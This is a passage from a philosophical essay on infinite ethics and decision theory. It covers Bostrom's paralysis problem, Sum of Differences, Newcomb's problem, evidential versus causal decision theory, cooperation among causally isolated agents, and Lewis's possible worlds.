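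The approach also depends on physics. It avoids infinities only because nothing travels faster than light and because, according to current cosmology, our future light cone contains a finite number of lives. If the laws of nature were different, the same moral theory might imply that nothing we do matters. Anyone who thinks a moral theory should give sensible answers in every possible case will find this unacceptable, but Bostrom thinks others might accept it.

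His most serious objection is that the agent can't be certain of the physics. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that she can affect infinitely many places, changing the value of each by at least some fixed amount. A billionth of infinity is still infinity, so if her act might do infinite good and might do infinite harm, its expected value is undefined, even though she has counted only its effects. We can't be certain of the physics either, so the paralysis returns for us.

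She could try to exclude this possibility by counting only effects inside her future light cone, whatever the truth about physics. But suppose new experiments convinced her that signals can travel faster than light, and that pressing a certain button would torture people outside the cone. Under this rule, she would disregard the torture, which is surely wrong. The isolation argument doesn't justify disregarding it, because that argument excludes only events that are the same whichever option she takes, and the torture depends on whether she presses the button.

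The stipulation might not even keep the numbers finite. An agent could affect infinitely many places without any influence travelling faster than light if, for example, space is infinite and the universe goes through endless cycles. The same could be true in a steady-state universe, which expands forever while new matter forms to fill the gaps.

Bostrom also considers having the agent count the whole world but choose differently. If nothing she does matters in an infinite world, she could base her choice on the possibility that the world is finite, where feeding the starving is clearly better than killing them. She would then do this even if she were 99% sure that the world is infinite. Worse, under Bostrom's version of this rule, she would first favour whatever most improves the odds of an infinitely good world over an infinitely bad one, and would use finite benefits, such as feeding the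 starving, only to break ties.

### Subtracting before adding

The argument for paralysis relies on comparing totals, but totals sometimes fail to show which world is better, even when nobody is making a choice. Suppose two worlds contain the same infinitely many people, who all have welfare 1 in the first world and welfare 2 in the second. Both totals are infinite, yet almost everyone would agree that the second world is better.

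A natural remedy is to compare the worlds one place at a time. A "place" here can be a person, a moment or a region of space and time. Write V_A(l) for the value at place l in world A, and count it as 0 if the place doesn't exist in that world. Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle, Sum of Differences, is that A is better than B if

$$\sum_{l}\bigl(V_A(l)-V_B(l)\bigr) > 0$$

and that the two are equally good if the sum is 0. The sum has to come out the same in whatever order one adds the terms. It does so unless the gains add up to infinity and the losses do too.

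The following example is theirs, with people as the places.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Each of infinitely many others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| World B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, so A is better, even though both worlds have infinite total welfare. The infinitely many others add nothing to the sum as long as each has the same welfare in both worlds.

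Sum of Differences repairs the isolation argument. Subtracting 7 + b from 10 + b fails when b is infinite, because both totals are infinite before the subtraction starts. Sum of Differences subtracts one place at a time and then adds up the differences, so the isolated places each contribute zero. It also answers Bostrom's complaint that the causal approach recommends acts that don't improve the world. By this measure, raising one person in the endless line from 1 to 2 makes the whole world better by 1.

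Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan defended the principle in 1997, and Tarsney and Wilkinson say that almost every proposal for extending additive theories to infinite worlds implies it.

### When the order matters

The principle is much less helpful when two worlds differ in infinitely many places. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe an infinite future population whose welfare would vary widely between individuals under one set of values and be more equal under another.

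| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | And so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | … |
| More equal | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | … |
| Difference | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | … |

Sum of Differences gives no answer here, because the result depends on the order in which we add the differences. If we add them from left to right, the running totals are −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and so on, which rise without limit. This suggests that the unequal future is better. If we instead take three odd-numbered places for every even-numbered one, each group of four contributes −1 − 1 − 1 + 2 = −1, and the running total falls without limit. Both orders eventually count every place exactly once.

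If the places are regions of space or moments in time, they already have an order, and it seems reasonable to use it. The unequal future then ranks higher, because it averages 4 per place over any long stretch and the more equal one averages 3.5. But people don't come in any order that obviously matters morally. Bostrom illustrates this with Hilbert's Hotel, which has infinitely many rooms. In one arrangement, the guests' welfare runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on, and in another it runs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The first looks better, because two out of three guests are happy instead of one. Yet the guests could get from one arrangement to the other by swapping rooms, without anyone becoming happier or less happy.

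Philosophers disagree about whether to add up value person by person or in some other way. *Infinite utility* (2021) lists Vallentyne, John Broome and Amanda Askell among those who favour adding by person, while Wilkinson has argued for adding by position in space and time. The choice wouldn't affect the total in a finite world, but it can reverse which outcome is judged better in an infinite one.

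Imagine a hotel with a room for every whole number, positive, negative and zero, in which the guest in room n has welfare n. Now everyone's welfare rises by 1 and everyone moves up two rooms. Every guest is better off, but every room now holds someone with lower welfare than its previous guest had. Room 10, for example, used to hold a guest with welfare 10 and now holds the guest from room 8, whose welfare is 9. Whether the change makes things better or worse depends on whether we compare welfare guest by guest or room by room.

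Anonymity implies that it is neither, since there is exactly one guest at each level of welfare before and after. Most proposals therefore keep Anonymity only for rearrangements of finitely many people. But Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a proof that even with this limited form of Anonymity, no explicitly describable ranking of infinite worlds can both compare every pair and always count it as an improvement when every place gains.

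Different arithmetic removes only part of the difficulty. The hyperreal numbers include infinite numbers that do get bigger when one adds 1. Bostrom tries representing a world by its running totals, so that 1, 1, 1, 1, … becomes the infinite number (1, 2, 3, 4, …). Raising the second value from 1 to 3 gives (1, 4, 5, 6, …), which is larger by exactly 2, so finite improvements count again. But suppose one world has 0 everywhere and another repeats 1, −2, 1 forever. The second world's running totals go 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0, … and never settle above or below zero, so which world is better depends on an arbitrary choice in how one sets up the hyperreals.

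### Choosing between infinite gambles

An agent who has to take risks needs to know both which of two worlds is better and whether a 10% chance of the better one is worth a given sacrifice. In *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, Arntzenius (2014) proposes working out the expected value at each place and then comparing the options place by place. With this method, the order of the places makes no difference in many realistic cases.

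Wilkinson reverses the order. He first sums the differences between the options in each possible state of the world, then takes the expected value of that sum. The two methods usually agree, but Tarsney and Wilkinson note that they can conflict in infinite worlds. The following gamble, constructed for illustration, shows how. It affects only two people in any one state, but chance determines which two.

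| Probability | Gain | Loss | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Person 1 gains 2 | Person 2 loses 4 | −2 |
| 1/4 | Person 2 gains 12 | Person 3 loses 16 | −4 |
| 1/8 | Person 3 gains 40 | Person 4 loses 48 | −8 |
| 1/16 | Person 4 gains 112 | Person 5 loses 128 | −16 |

The pattern continues forever. Person 2 has a 1/4 chance of gaining 12 and a 1/2 chance of losing 4, which is an expected gain of 3 − 2 = 1. Everyone else in the sequence also has an expected gain of 1, so on Arntzenius's method the agent should take the gamble. But the total falls whatever the outcome, so on Wilkinson's method she should refuse. Refusing seems more sensible because she knows in advance that she would regret accepting, though it means turning down a gamble that everyone has reason to want for their own sake.

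Tarsney and Wilkinson avoid taking sides by using a weaker principle that both methods imply. Write P_A(V(l) = v) for the probability that place l has value v if the agent chooses A. Then A is better than B if

$$\sum_{l,\,v} v\,\bigl(P_A(V(l)=v)-P_B(V(l)=v)\bigr) > 0$$

in whatever order one adds the terms. A place drops out of the sum if each level of value is equally likely there under both options. The agent doesn't need to know what happens in such a place, or even that her choice won't change it. It is enough that her evidence gives her no reason to expect one change rather than another.

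### Acting as if only the finite part existed

If an agent's options differ in their prospects at only finitely many places, this principle lets her compare the expected totals at those places and forget the rest. Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that most of the proposed methods allow her to reason as if the finite, affectable part of the universe were all there is. Someone deciding whether to save a village can add up the effects on the villagers just as she would in a finite world. (This assumes that her choice matters only for what it causes. If it also counts as evidence about what her distant copies do, it may change the prospects of infinitely many places.)

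The conclusion still holds in one case where we might affect infinitely many places. On some versions of the standard cosmological model, after the stars have burned out and all usable energy is gone, random fluctuations will occasionally produce conscious brains, forever. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains. Small changes in gravity or electric fields could alter which ones appear, so saving the village today may change the experiences of infinitely many of them, but nobody can predict how. The probability that a particular brain appears at a particular place and time is the same whether or not the agent saves the village, so the brains don't affect the comparison between the two choices.

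Predictable effects on infinitely many places would be a different matter, and Tarsney and Wilkinson think we can't rule them out. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to simulate infinitely many minds by carrying out infinitely many computations in a finite time. Both are speculative, but anything that makes humanity more likely to survive this century also makes it slightly more likely that someone will eventually do these things.

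Sometimes the principle can still rank the options. Suppose an act raises the chance that an infinite population comes into existence from 50% to 51%, and everyone in it would have welfare 1. The act is better because every term in the sum is positive. It is infinitely better, so no finite benefit could outweigh it, even if the chance rose by only one in a trillion. This is a more extreme version of fanaticism, because the prize no longer has to grow as its probability shrinks.

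Other cases have no clear answer at all.

- The infinite population would contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, and the act makes it more likely to exist.
- The act doesn't affect whether such a population exists, but it changes which people are in it.
- The act makes the unequal future (2, 6, 2, 6, …) slightly more likely and the more equal one (3, 4, 3, 4, …) slightly less likely.

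Tarsney and Wilkinson find it plausible that neither option is better in cases like these, and that we face such cases whenever our choices affect the long-term future. If so, an additive theory would give little guidance on some of the choices that seem most important. They suspect that many people would rather give up the theory than accept this, but they hope someone will find an extension of it that leaves fewer gaps.

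None of these unsolved cases involves isolated events, because the agent can affect the new universes and simulated minds. The problem comes from the possibility that she can affect an infinite amount of value, so infinite value beyond her reach doesn't interfere with her reasoning.

### Is the value at stake finite?

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that an infinite world beyond our reach needn't worry us because, unless current physics is wrong in quite specific ways, no decision can affect more than a finite amount of value.

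The speed of light and the accelerating expansion of space limit an agent's reach to a finite region. Her time is finite too, since ordinary matter will probably decay and the universe will run down to a state that nothing done today can influence. A finite region with finite energy can also store only a finite amount of information. One well-supported limit implies a maximum of about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits for the whole reachable universe. Matter can therefore be arranged there in only finitely many ways, so there are only finitely many outcomes to rank.

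Hints that dark energy is weakening undermine this argument less than one might expect. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating, there might be no horizon, and our descendants could keep settling new galaxies indefinitely. But at any given time they would have reached only finitely many. Sandberg and Manheim point out that for the total to be infinite, matter would also have to last forever and the universe would have to keep getting colder, so that a limited supply of energy could power an unlimited amount of thought.

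Their reply to Bostrom is that a decision's value depends only on its effects, so the infinite remainder of the universe is irrelevant. By itself, this restates the causal approach, so Bostrom's first objection to that approach still applies. Sum of Differences adds the missing explanation of how a finite effect can improve an infinite world.

They have more difficulty with the chance that the physics is wrong. They observe that new theories have tended to impose tighter limits than old ones. Relativity, for instance, rules out speeds that Newton's mechanics allowed. This is a reason to think the chance is small, but any chance above zero would bring infinity into the calculation.

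They also argue that some probabilities are too small to mean anything, and that a rational person shouldn't base decisions on an event so improbable that no evidence could ever convince her it had happened. They set the cutoff using the number of possible quantum states of the visible universe, about e to the power 10¹²³. But a commenter on *The upper limit of value*, a forum discussion of the paper, puts the chance that we're wrong about physics being finite above 0.1%. That may be too high, but a reasonable estimate would surely still be far above the cutoff.

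The same commenter mentions the separate worry that an option can have infinite expected value even if all its outcomes are finite, as in the St Petersburg game. A known maximum on value would rule out such options. But an agent who is unsure how high the maximum is could still face one if her probabilities for very high values fall off slowly enough.

They also suggest, more promisingly, that the agent needn't maximise expected value here. People often defend risk-neutrality by saying that gains and losses even out over many bets, or that one can hedge a bet in a market. Neither is possible with a single question about which laws of nature are true. An agent who accepted this could give little or no weight to a small chance of infinite value. But she would then have to reject fanaticism, which brings back the problem that her choices may depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

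Sandberg and Manheim concede in their conclusion that any probability of error in their argument makes the expected value infinite.

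## Can a choice matter for events it does not cause?

The second step of the isolation argument is that an isolated event is the same whichever option the agent takes. This is open to doubt if her choice can be evidence about events it doesn't cause.

Suppose two computers light years apart run the same deterministic program on the same input. Neither can affect the other before they finish, but anyone who sees the first print "yes" can be sure that the second prints "yes" too. *Can you control the past?*, an online essay, imagines that the two programs are agents playing a game. It concludes that such an agent can control events it has no causal contact with, and that "you can write on whiteboards light-years away". The obvious reply is that the agent controls only its own whiteboard and merely learns from it what is on the other. Since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the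 physicist William Newcomb, decision theorists have argued about whether this difference between controlling and learning matters.

### Newcomb's problem

Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents the puzzle as a game show. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The contestant can take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday an oracle predicted her choice, and a mechanism put the million in the opaque box only if the oracle predicted that she would take that box alone. Whichever option she considers, she is 99% confident that the oracle predicted correctly.

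In evidential decision theory, the value of an option depends on how good the world is likely to be given that she chooses it. If she takes one box, there is a 99% chance that it contains the million, so the option is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, there is only a 1% chance that the million is there, so the option is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. On this theory, she should therefore take one box.

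Causal decision theory judges each option by its expected effects. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing she does now can change that. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. So by this theory she should take both, whatever q is.

People who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended the causal theory, accepted this but denied that it showed he had made a mistake. He said that he and his allies had never had a chance at the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Kment describes another argument for taking both boxes. If the contestant could see inside the opaque box, she would want both boxes whatever she saw. She already knows this, so it seems that she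 should choose as her better-informed self would.

### What the causal theory holds fixed

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, sets out the formulas behind the two answers. For an option A with possible outcomes O, the evidential theory uses ordinary conditional probabilities:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{O}P(O\mid A)\,u(A,O)$$

where u(A, O) is how good it is to choose A and get O. The causal theory replaces the conditional probability with a sum:

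$$CEU(A)=\sum_{O}\Bigl[\sum_{K}P(K)\,P(O\mid A;K)\Bigr]u(A,O)$$

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her choice. Newcomb's problem has two, one with the million in the box and one without. The conditional probability in the first formula weights each K by P(K | A), its probability given that she chooses A. The causal theory uses P(K) instead, which leaves out any evidence her choice gives about K.

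Now take an event E that the agent cannot affect. Once K is given, her choice makes no further difference to the probability of E, so P(E | A; K) = P(E | K). The probability that the causal theory assigns to E is therefore

$$P_c(E\mid A)=\sum_{K}P(K)\,P(E\mid K)$$

The option A does not appear on the right-hand side. Cavalcanti notes that, given relativity, the rule can cover everything outside the act's future light cone. The causal theory therefore treats isolated events as background by definition, and under an additive axiology their expected value cancels out when options are compared.

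On the evidential theory, the isolated region contributes to the value of an option A the sum of P(E | A)u(E) over the events E that might happen there. This sum can differ between options even though no signal will ever pass between the region and the agent. The second step of the isolation argument therefore depends on which decision theory is right, and physics can't settle that.

### Cooperation without contact

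The two theories agree about most isolated events. An agent on Earth learns nothing about a storm in a distant galaxy from her choice of tea or coffee. The exceptions are events that depend on reasoning like her own, especially the decisions of other agents.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply "C" or "D" without consulting one another. Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. A player gets more by sending D, whatever the others do. But each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and only $5 if everyone sends D.

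The letter also explains that Hofstadter picked the players because they think alike about problems of this kind. Hofstadter argued that they should send C, because the reasoning that leads one player to an answer will lead the others to the same answer. He called this way of reasoning superrationality and compared it to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. When he tried a similar game on his friends, though, fourteen defected and six cooperated.

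Oesterheld applies the idea to agents who can never interact. The universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations, and some of their members probably think about such problems much as people here do. Each may be able to promote something that agents elsewhere value with little sacrifice. If an agent here does so, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere do too, and some of them may promote what she values.

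The following hypothetical case shows when this would be worthwhile. Ada and Ben live in regions that are causally isolated from each other. Ada wants there to be great art, Ben wants there to be less suffering, and each cares about both regions. If Ada acts selfishly, she uses her region's resources to produce 10 units of what she values and none of what Ben values. If she compromises, she produces 7 units of each. Ben has the same two options. The table shows the total amount of what Ada values across both regions.

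| | Ben compromises | Ben acts selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| Ada compromises | 14 | 7 |
| Ada acts selfishly | 17 | 10 |

Suppose that Ben makes the same choice as Ada with probability p, whichever she chooses. If she compromises, she can expect 7 + 7p. If she acts selfishly, he compromises only if he fails to match her, so she can expect 10 + 7(1 − p). On the evidential theory, she should compromise if

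$$7+7p>10+7(1-p),\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\tfrac{5}{7}\approx 0.71$$

At p = 0.9, compromising is worth 13.3 and acting selfishly 10.7. At p = 0.6, the figures are 11.2 and 12.8.

On the causal theory, Ben compromises with some probability q, which is the same whatever Ada does. Compromising is worth 7 + 7q and acting selfishly 10 + 7q, so acting selfishly is always better by 3. A causal agent therefore never compromises, even with an exact copy. She might wish that she and her copy had both made a binding commitment beforehand. Oesterheld points out that a causal agent would make one if she expected somebody to copy her tomorrow, because her commitment today would then cause the copy to cooperate. But Ben isn't a copy of any future version of Ada, so no commitment she makes affects him.

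The case for compromise also depends on Ada valuing what happens in Ben's region. If she cares only about art in her own region, compromising gives her 7 and acting selfishly gives her 10, and Ben's choice is irrelevant even if it is certain to match hers. Because their choices are correlated, hers is evidence about what happens in Ben's region, but that evidence can affect what she should do only if she cares what happens there.

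Ben has to care about her region too. Otherwise her compromise is worth nothing to him, and he has no similar reason to compromise. Oesterheld adds that the agents must value states of the world and not only their own experiences or conduct, must know enough about each other's values to promote them, and must be able to do so with a small enough sacrifice that everyone ends up better off.

The agents don't need to be able to help each other directly. Suppose Ada can help only Ben, Ben can help only a third agent, and the third agent can help only Ada. If they all reason alike, Ada's decision to help Ben is evidence that the third agent will help her.

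### Does correlation give a reason to act?

The causal theorist can say that Ada confuses making something happen with getting good news about it. Cavalcanti illustrates this with an imaginary discovery that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that a gene that nearly always causes cancer also makes people more likely to smoke. 20% of smokers have the gene, compared with 2% of non-smokers. Fred would enjoy smoking, which he values at 1, and he values cancer at −100. If he uses the statistics as his conditional probabilities, the expected value of smoking under the evidential theory is 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19, and that of not smoking is 0.02 × (−100) = −2. According to the theory, it seems he shouldn't smoke, even though abstaining would do nothing to protect him. Most people think he should smoke.

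Evidential theorists usually reply that the statistics are the wrong probabilities for Fred. If the gene works by giving people a craving, he can notice whether he has one, and whether he then smokes gives him no further evidence about the gene. Oesterheld makes a similar point about somebody who abstains after reading the research and applying the evidential theory. That reasoning already explains why he abstains, so abstaining is hardly evidence that he lacks the gene, just as wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler has been on.

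Oesterheld also argues that the two kinds of correlation differ. A gene influences Fred's choice, while Ada's and Ben's choices are linked because the two of them reason similarly. Some decision theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and a version of the causal theory by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, recommend ignoring the gene but cooperating with similar reasoners. So someone can reject the evidential answer in Fred's case without accepting the causal answer in Ada's.

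A correlation can also disappear when an agent learns more. Oesterheld imagines that a player in the letter game takes her reply to the post office, where a clerk with an excellent record of predictions tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will send D. Her own C is then no longer evidence that the others will cooperate, and she may as well defect. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in actual games, where 97% of people defected when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. Superrational reasoning would explain the difference, although the usual explanation is that people are being irrational. Oesterheld also doubts that people reason this way much in daily life.

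Isolation therefore helps Ada's case in one respect. No clerk can ever tell her what Ben did, so her own choice remains some of the best evidence she will have about his.

No experiment can settle whether an agent should act on a correlation between her choice and events it does not cause. If two exact copies both cooperate and do well, the causal theorist will say that each would have done better by defecting while the other cooperated. The causal theory and its rival predict the same results for the choice an agent makes, and differ only over what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise.

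### Estimating the correlation and the other agent's values

One agent's choice is evidence about another's only if the two have similar reasons. If Ada compromises because of superrational reasoning, she learns nothing about agents who have never heard of it or who think it is silly. She also can't exploit the correlation by adopting the rule "everyone should compromise except Ada", because the same reasoning would lead Ben to "everyone should compromise except Ben".

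These are only rough guides. Oesterheld says the general principles are difficult to pin down, and he suspects there is no simple way to calculate how strongly two agents' decisions correlate. A value of 0.71 is very demanding, because Ada's compromise would have to raise the probability that Ben compromises from 29% to 71%. It is hard to see why she should expect such a strong correlation with a stranger from another civilisation.

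Oesterheld answers that there may be enormous numbers of agents. Even if 99.99% of them don't correlate with Ada at all, that could leave a billion who do. If each of these is one percentage point more likely to compromise given that she does, her compromise means she can expect ten million more.

This answer is incomplete, because some of those agents may share Ada's values. When one of them compromises, what she values falls from 10 to 7. When an agent with Ben's values compromises, what she values rises from 0 to 7. Let s be the expected number of extra compromises by agents with her values, including her own, and d the expected number by agents with Ben's values. On the evidential theory she should compromise only if

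$$7d>3s$$

With just Ada and Ben, s is 1 and d is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which gives the earlier threshold of 5/7. In a universe with equally many agents of each kind, her choice could have a tiny effect on each individual's probability, but the effect on those with Ben's values would need to be at least 43% as large as on those with hers. Large numbers can make up for weak correlations, but they don't help if she correlates mainly with people who already want what she wants.

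Oesterheld thinks Ada correlates with both kinds of agent, because agents can follow the same decision theory whatever their goals are. Twenty sadists playing for hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as twenty people playing for money. This makes it plausible that Ada correlates with agents who have other values, but it doesn't show how strongly.

Ada might also worry about agents who tend to do the opposite of what she does. Oesterheld replies that this can only be so common, because if Ada always does the opposite of Ben and Ben always does the opposite of Cleo, then Ada always does the same as Cleo. In a group of n agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two agents (a measure of how far their choices vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). An average agent's covariances with all the others can therefore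 add up to as much as (n − 1)/4 but no less than −1/4. Ada therefore has reason to expect positive correlations to matter more than negative ones, unless she has reason to think she is unusual.

Ada is also uncertain about what Ben values. If she knows too little about him, her compromise might achieve only v units of what he values instead of 7. If he knows equally little about her, she should compromise only if v(2p − 1) is greater than 3. When v is 4, p has to be above 0.875. When v is 3 or less, compromise is no better, even if he is certain to match her.

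Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. A mind that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single experience. Oesterheld replies that people help each other without a complete description of each other's values, and that studying biological and cultural evolution provides at least weak evidence about what evolved beings elsewhere care about. He would leave most of the details to our descendants, who should know more.

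The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published his paper, lists later work in its *Overview*, including papers on agents in unequal positions and on when an evidential agent would look for evidence about correlations. But the organisation says the subject is not currently a research priority.

### Betting on the past

The best-known recent challenge to the causal theory involves the past. In Betting on the Past, a case Kment adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, an agent is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. She can raise her arm or leave it down, and either choice places a bet on P, the proposition that the laws and the state of the universe at noon yesterday guarantee that she leaves her arm down.

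| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | She wins $10 | She loses $1 |
| She leaves it down | She wins $1 | She loses $10 |

She can't affect the laws or yesterday's state, so under the standard causal theory the probability of P is the same for both options. Raising her arm is $9 better whether P is true or false, so according to the theory she should raise it. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she leaves it down, P is true and she wins $1. The other two results are impossible. Ahmed and Kment conclude that she should leave her arm down.

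P is part of the background as the causal theory defines it, and an agent who ignores its connection with her choice ends up $2 worse off. This seems a strong objection to the claim that she can always treat what she can't affect as independent of her choice. Ahmed's case supports Ada's compromise less strongly, because the agent in it is certain of the connection. A causal theorist could accept Ahmed's verdict and still deny that a 90% correlation with Ben is a reason to do anything.

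Many causal theorists think the fault lies elsewhere. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, traces the trouble to the usual account of what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. If the laws are deterministic, this account implies that either the laws would have been broken or the distant past would have been different. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* also traces the trouble to this account and proposes two repairs, one of which adds impossible worlds to the account. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, develops an alternative on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different.

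Cian Dorr instead holds that the past would have been different. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, observes that a causal theory built on this view gives the answer Ahmed wants. Kment replies with a second bet, on whether the laws are such that yesterday's actual state leads to her arm staying down. On Dorr's view, the laws would be the same whichever option she took, so the theory again recommends raising her arm, and she loses. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that no theory in a broad class can give causal theorists the answers they want both in a bet on the laws and in a related version of Newcomb's problem.

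Cavalcanti uses quantum mechanics to make a similar objection, with a game that an ordinary optics laboratory could set up. Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane each have a long row of sealed boxes. Each box has a red button and a green one, and releases a marble of the chosen colour marked +1 or −1. They press their buttons at the same moment, so no signal can pass between the boxes in time. For each pair of boxes, the host multiplies the two numbers. He then averages the products for each combination of colours and calculates

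$$F=\langle rr\rangle+\langle rg\rangle+\langle gr\rangle-\langle gg\rangle$$

where ⟨rg⟩, for example, is the average when Alice presses red and Charlie green. Alice can take $1,000 and leave, or play for $1,000,000, which she wins if F is above 2.8.

Suppose each box contains a red and a green marble whose numbers don't depend on which buttons people will press. Call Alice's numbers a and Charlie's b. Each pair of boxes then contributes

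$$a_r(b_r+b_g)+a_g(b_r-b_g)$$

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so F can't average more than 2. But if the boxes contain entangled particles, F averages about 2√2, or 2.83, and nearly everyone who plays wins.

One possible explanation is that something in the past influenced both the numbers and the choice of buttons. If Alice believes this and follows the causal theory, she has to treat the numbers as independent of her choice. She then calculates that F will be at most 2 and takes the $1,000, however many winners she has seen. She could avoid this by believing instead that pressing a button affects the distant box faster than light. Cavalcanti concludes that either the causal theory is wrong or the rational bet depends on which causal explanation of quantum mechanics one believes.

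### A view between the two theories

Kment thinks the causal theory is right that agents should hold fixed the facts they can't affect, but wrong about how to do it. He proposes evaluating each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. In Ahmed's case, if the agent's raising her arm is compatible with the laws and yesterday's state, P must be false, so raising it loses $1. If leaving it down is compatible with them, P is true and she wins $1. So on his view she should leave it down.

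Kment shows that an agent who follows this rule should use the evidential theory on the assumption that unaffected facts determine her choice, and the causal theory on the assumption that they don't. If she is unsure, she should average the two assessments, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is.

The deterministic programs at the start of this section should therefore cooperate. For Ada, the answer depends on how she thinks human decisions come about. If she is certain that the laws and the past determine what she will do, she should compromise when p is above 0.71, but if she is certain that they don't, she should never compromise. If she gives both assessments equal weight, the evidential advantage of compromising, 14p − 10, must exceed the causal disadvantage of 3, so p must be above about 0.93.

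On Kment's view, whether to help distant strangers depends on whether determinism is true, which may seem odd. He also has to reject the principle that an option is better overall if it is better however the facts it does not affect turn out, and he accepts only a restricted version. The unrestricted principle is the main argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But Ahmed's case gives a reason to doubt it, since raising her arm is better whether P is true or false, and yet she loses by raising it.

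### The evidentialist's wager

An agent may still be unsure which theory is right. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 20% would take only one. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an uncertain altruistic agent should usually follow the evidential theory, even if she thinks the causal theory is considerably more likely to be right.

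"The Evidentialist's Wager" replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with medicine. The agent can take box B alone or both boxes. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take B alone, and otherwise none. If the predictor is perfect, taking B alone is better by nine lives on the evidential theory, and taking both is better by one life on the causal theory. Suppose the agent gives the evidential theory a probability of 10% and the causal theory 90%, and weights these differences by the probabilities. The result is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 lives in favor of taking B alone and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 lives in favor of taking both, so the two options tie.

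Now suppose that 99 agents in isolated galaxies face the same problem and always choose as she does. On the evidential theory, taking one box is now evidence of 900 extra lives saved, which is 90 after weighting. On the causal theory, her choice still makes a difference of one life, because she has no effect on the other agents. Even if she gives the evidential theory only a 1% probability, twelve such agents, including her, are enough to favour taking one box.

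The argument assumes that an agent should hedge between decision theories, and MacAskill and colleagues give several reasons for this. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, box A is empty and box B may contain $1,000,000. On the causal theory, taking both boxes is exactly as good as taking only B, because A adds nothing. On the evidential theory, taking only B is much better. Someone who is 90% confident in the causal theory loses nothing by its standards if she takes only B, so it seems clear that she should.

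In another example, a book from the year 10,000 proves which theory is correct, and the agent can read it for $5 before she decides about the medicine. If she ought to do whatever the true theory says, she shouldn't buy the book, because on both theories, paying $5 and then making a choice is worse than making the same choice for free. Yet refusing to pay seems reckless when lives are at stake.

Critics can question whether stakes can meaningfully be compared across theories. It is natural here to give a life the same value in both, but a causal theorist might deny that a life saved in a distant galaxy counts at all when the agent had no part in saving it. The argument also resembles fanaticism, because with enough correlated agents the same arithmetic works for any probability above zero that the evidential theory is right. MacAskill and colleagues say that hedging is appropriate when the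 agent's probabilities for the two theories aren't very different. If the universe contains infinitely many such agents, the evidential stakes may also be infinite, which brings back the problems of comparing infinite totals.

The wager gives Ada a reason to follow the evidential theory, which recommends acting selfishly rather than compromising if she correlates mostly with agents who share her values. It also raises the stakes only for someone who cares about people she can never meet. A doctor who cares only about her own patients still weighs nine lives against one, however many doctors elsewhere choose as she does.

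## Do other possible worlds and other quantum branches count?

Even a galaxy 90 billion light years away shares a past with Earth, but some philosophers and physicists believe in things that are much more isolated from us. David Lewis, who defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, believed in other universes that have no causal or spatial relation to ours. Some physicists believe that our universe keeps splitting into branches that can no longer affect one another.

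### Lewis's worlds

Philosophers often explain possibility in terms of possible worlds. "There could have been blue swans" means that some possible world contains blue swans, and "swans must be birds" means that all swans are birds in every possible world. Many of them take these worlds to be abstract objects. In *On the Plurality of Worlds*, Lewis (1986) defended modal realism, the view that possible worlds are concrete universes like our own.

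As Bricker explains in *David Lewis*, an introduction to the book, a world on this view is a whole whose parts are all related to one another in space or time, but not to anything outside it. Every way a world could be is the way some world is. Lewis relied mainly on a principle of recombination, which says roughly that anything can exist with or without anything else. If a unicorn could exist and a dragon could exist, some world contains copies of both, side by side.

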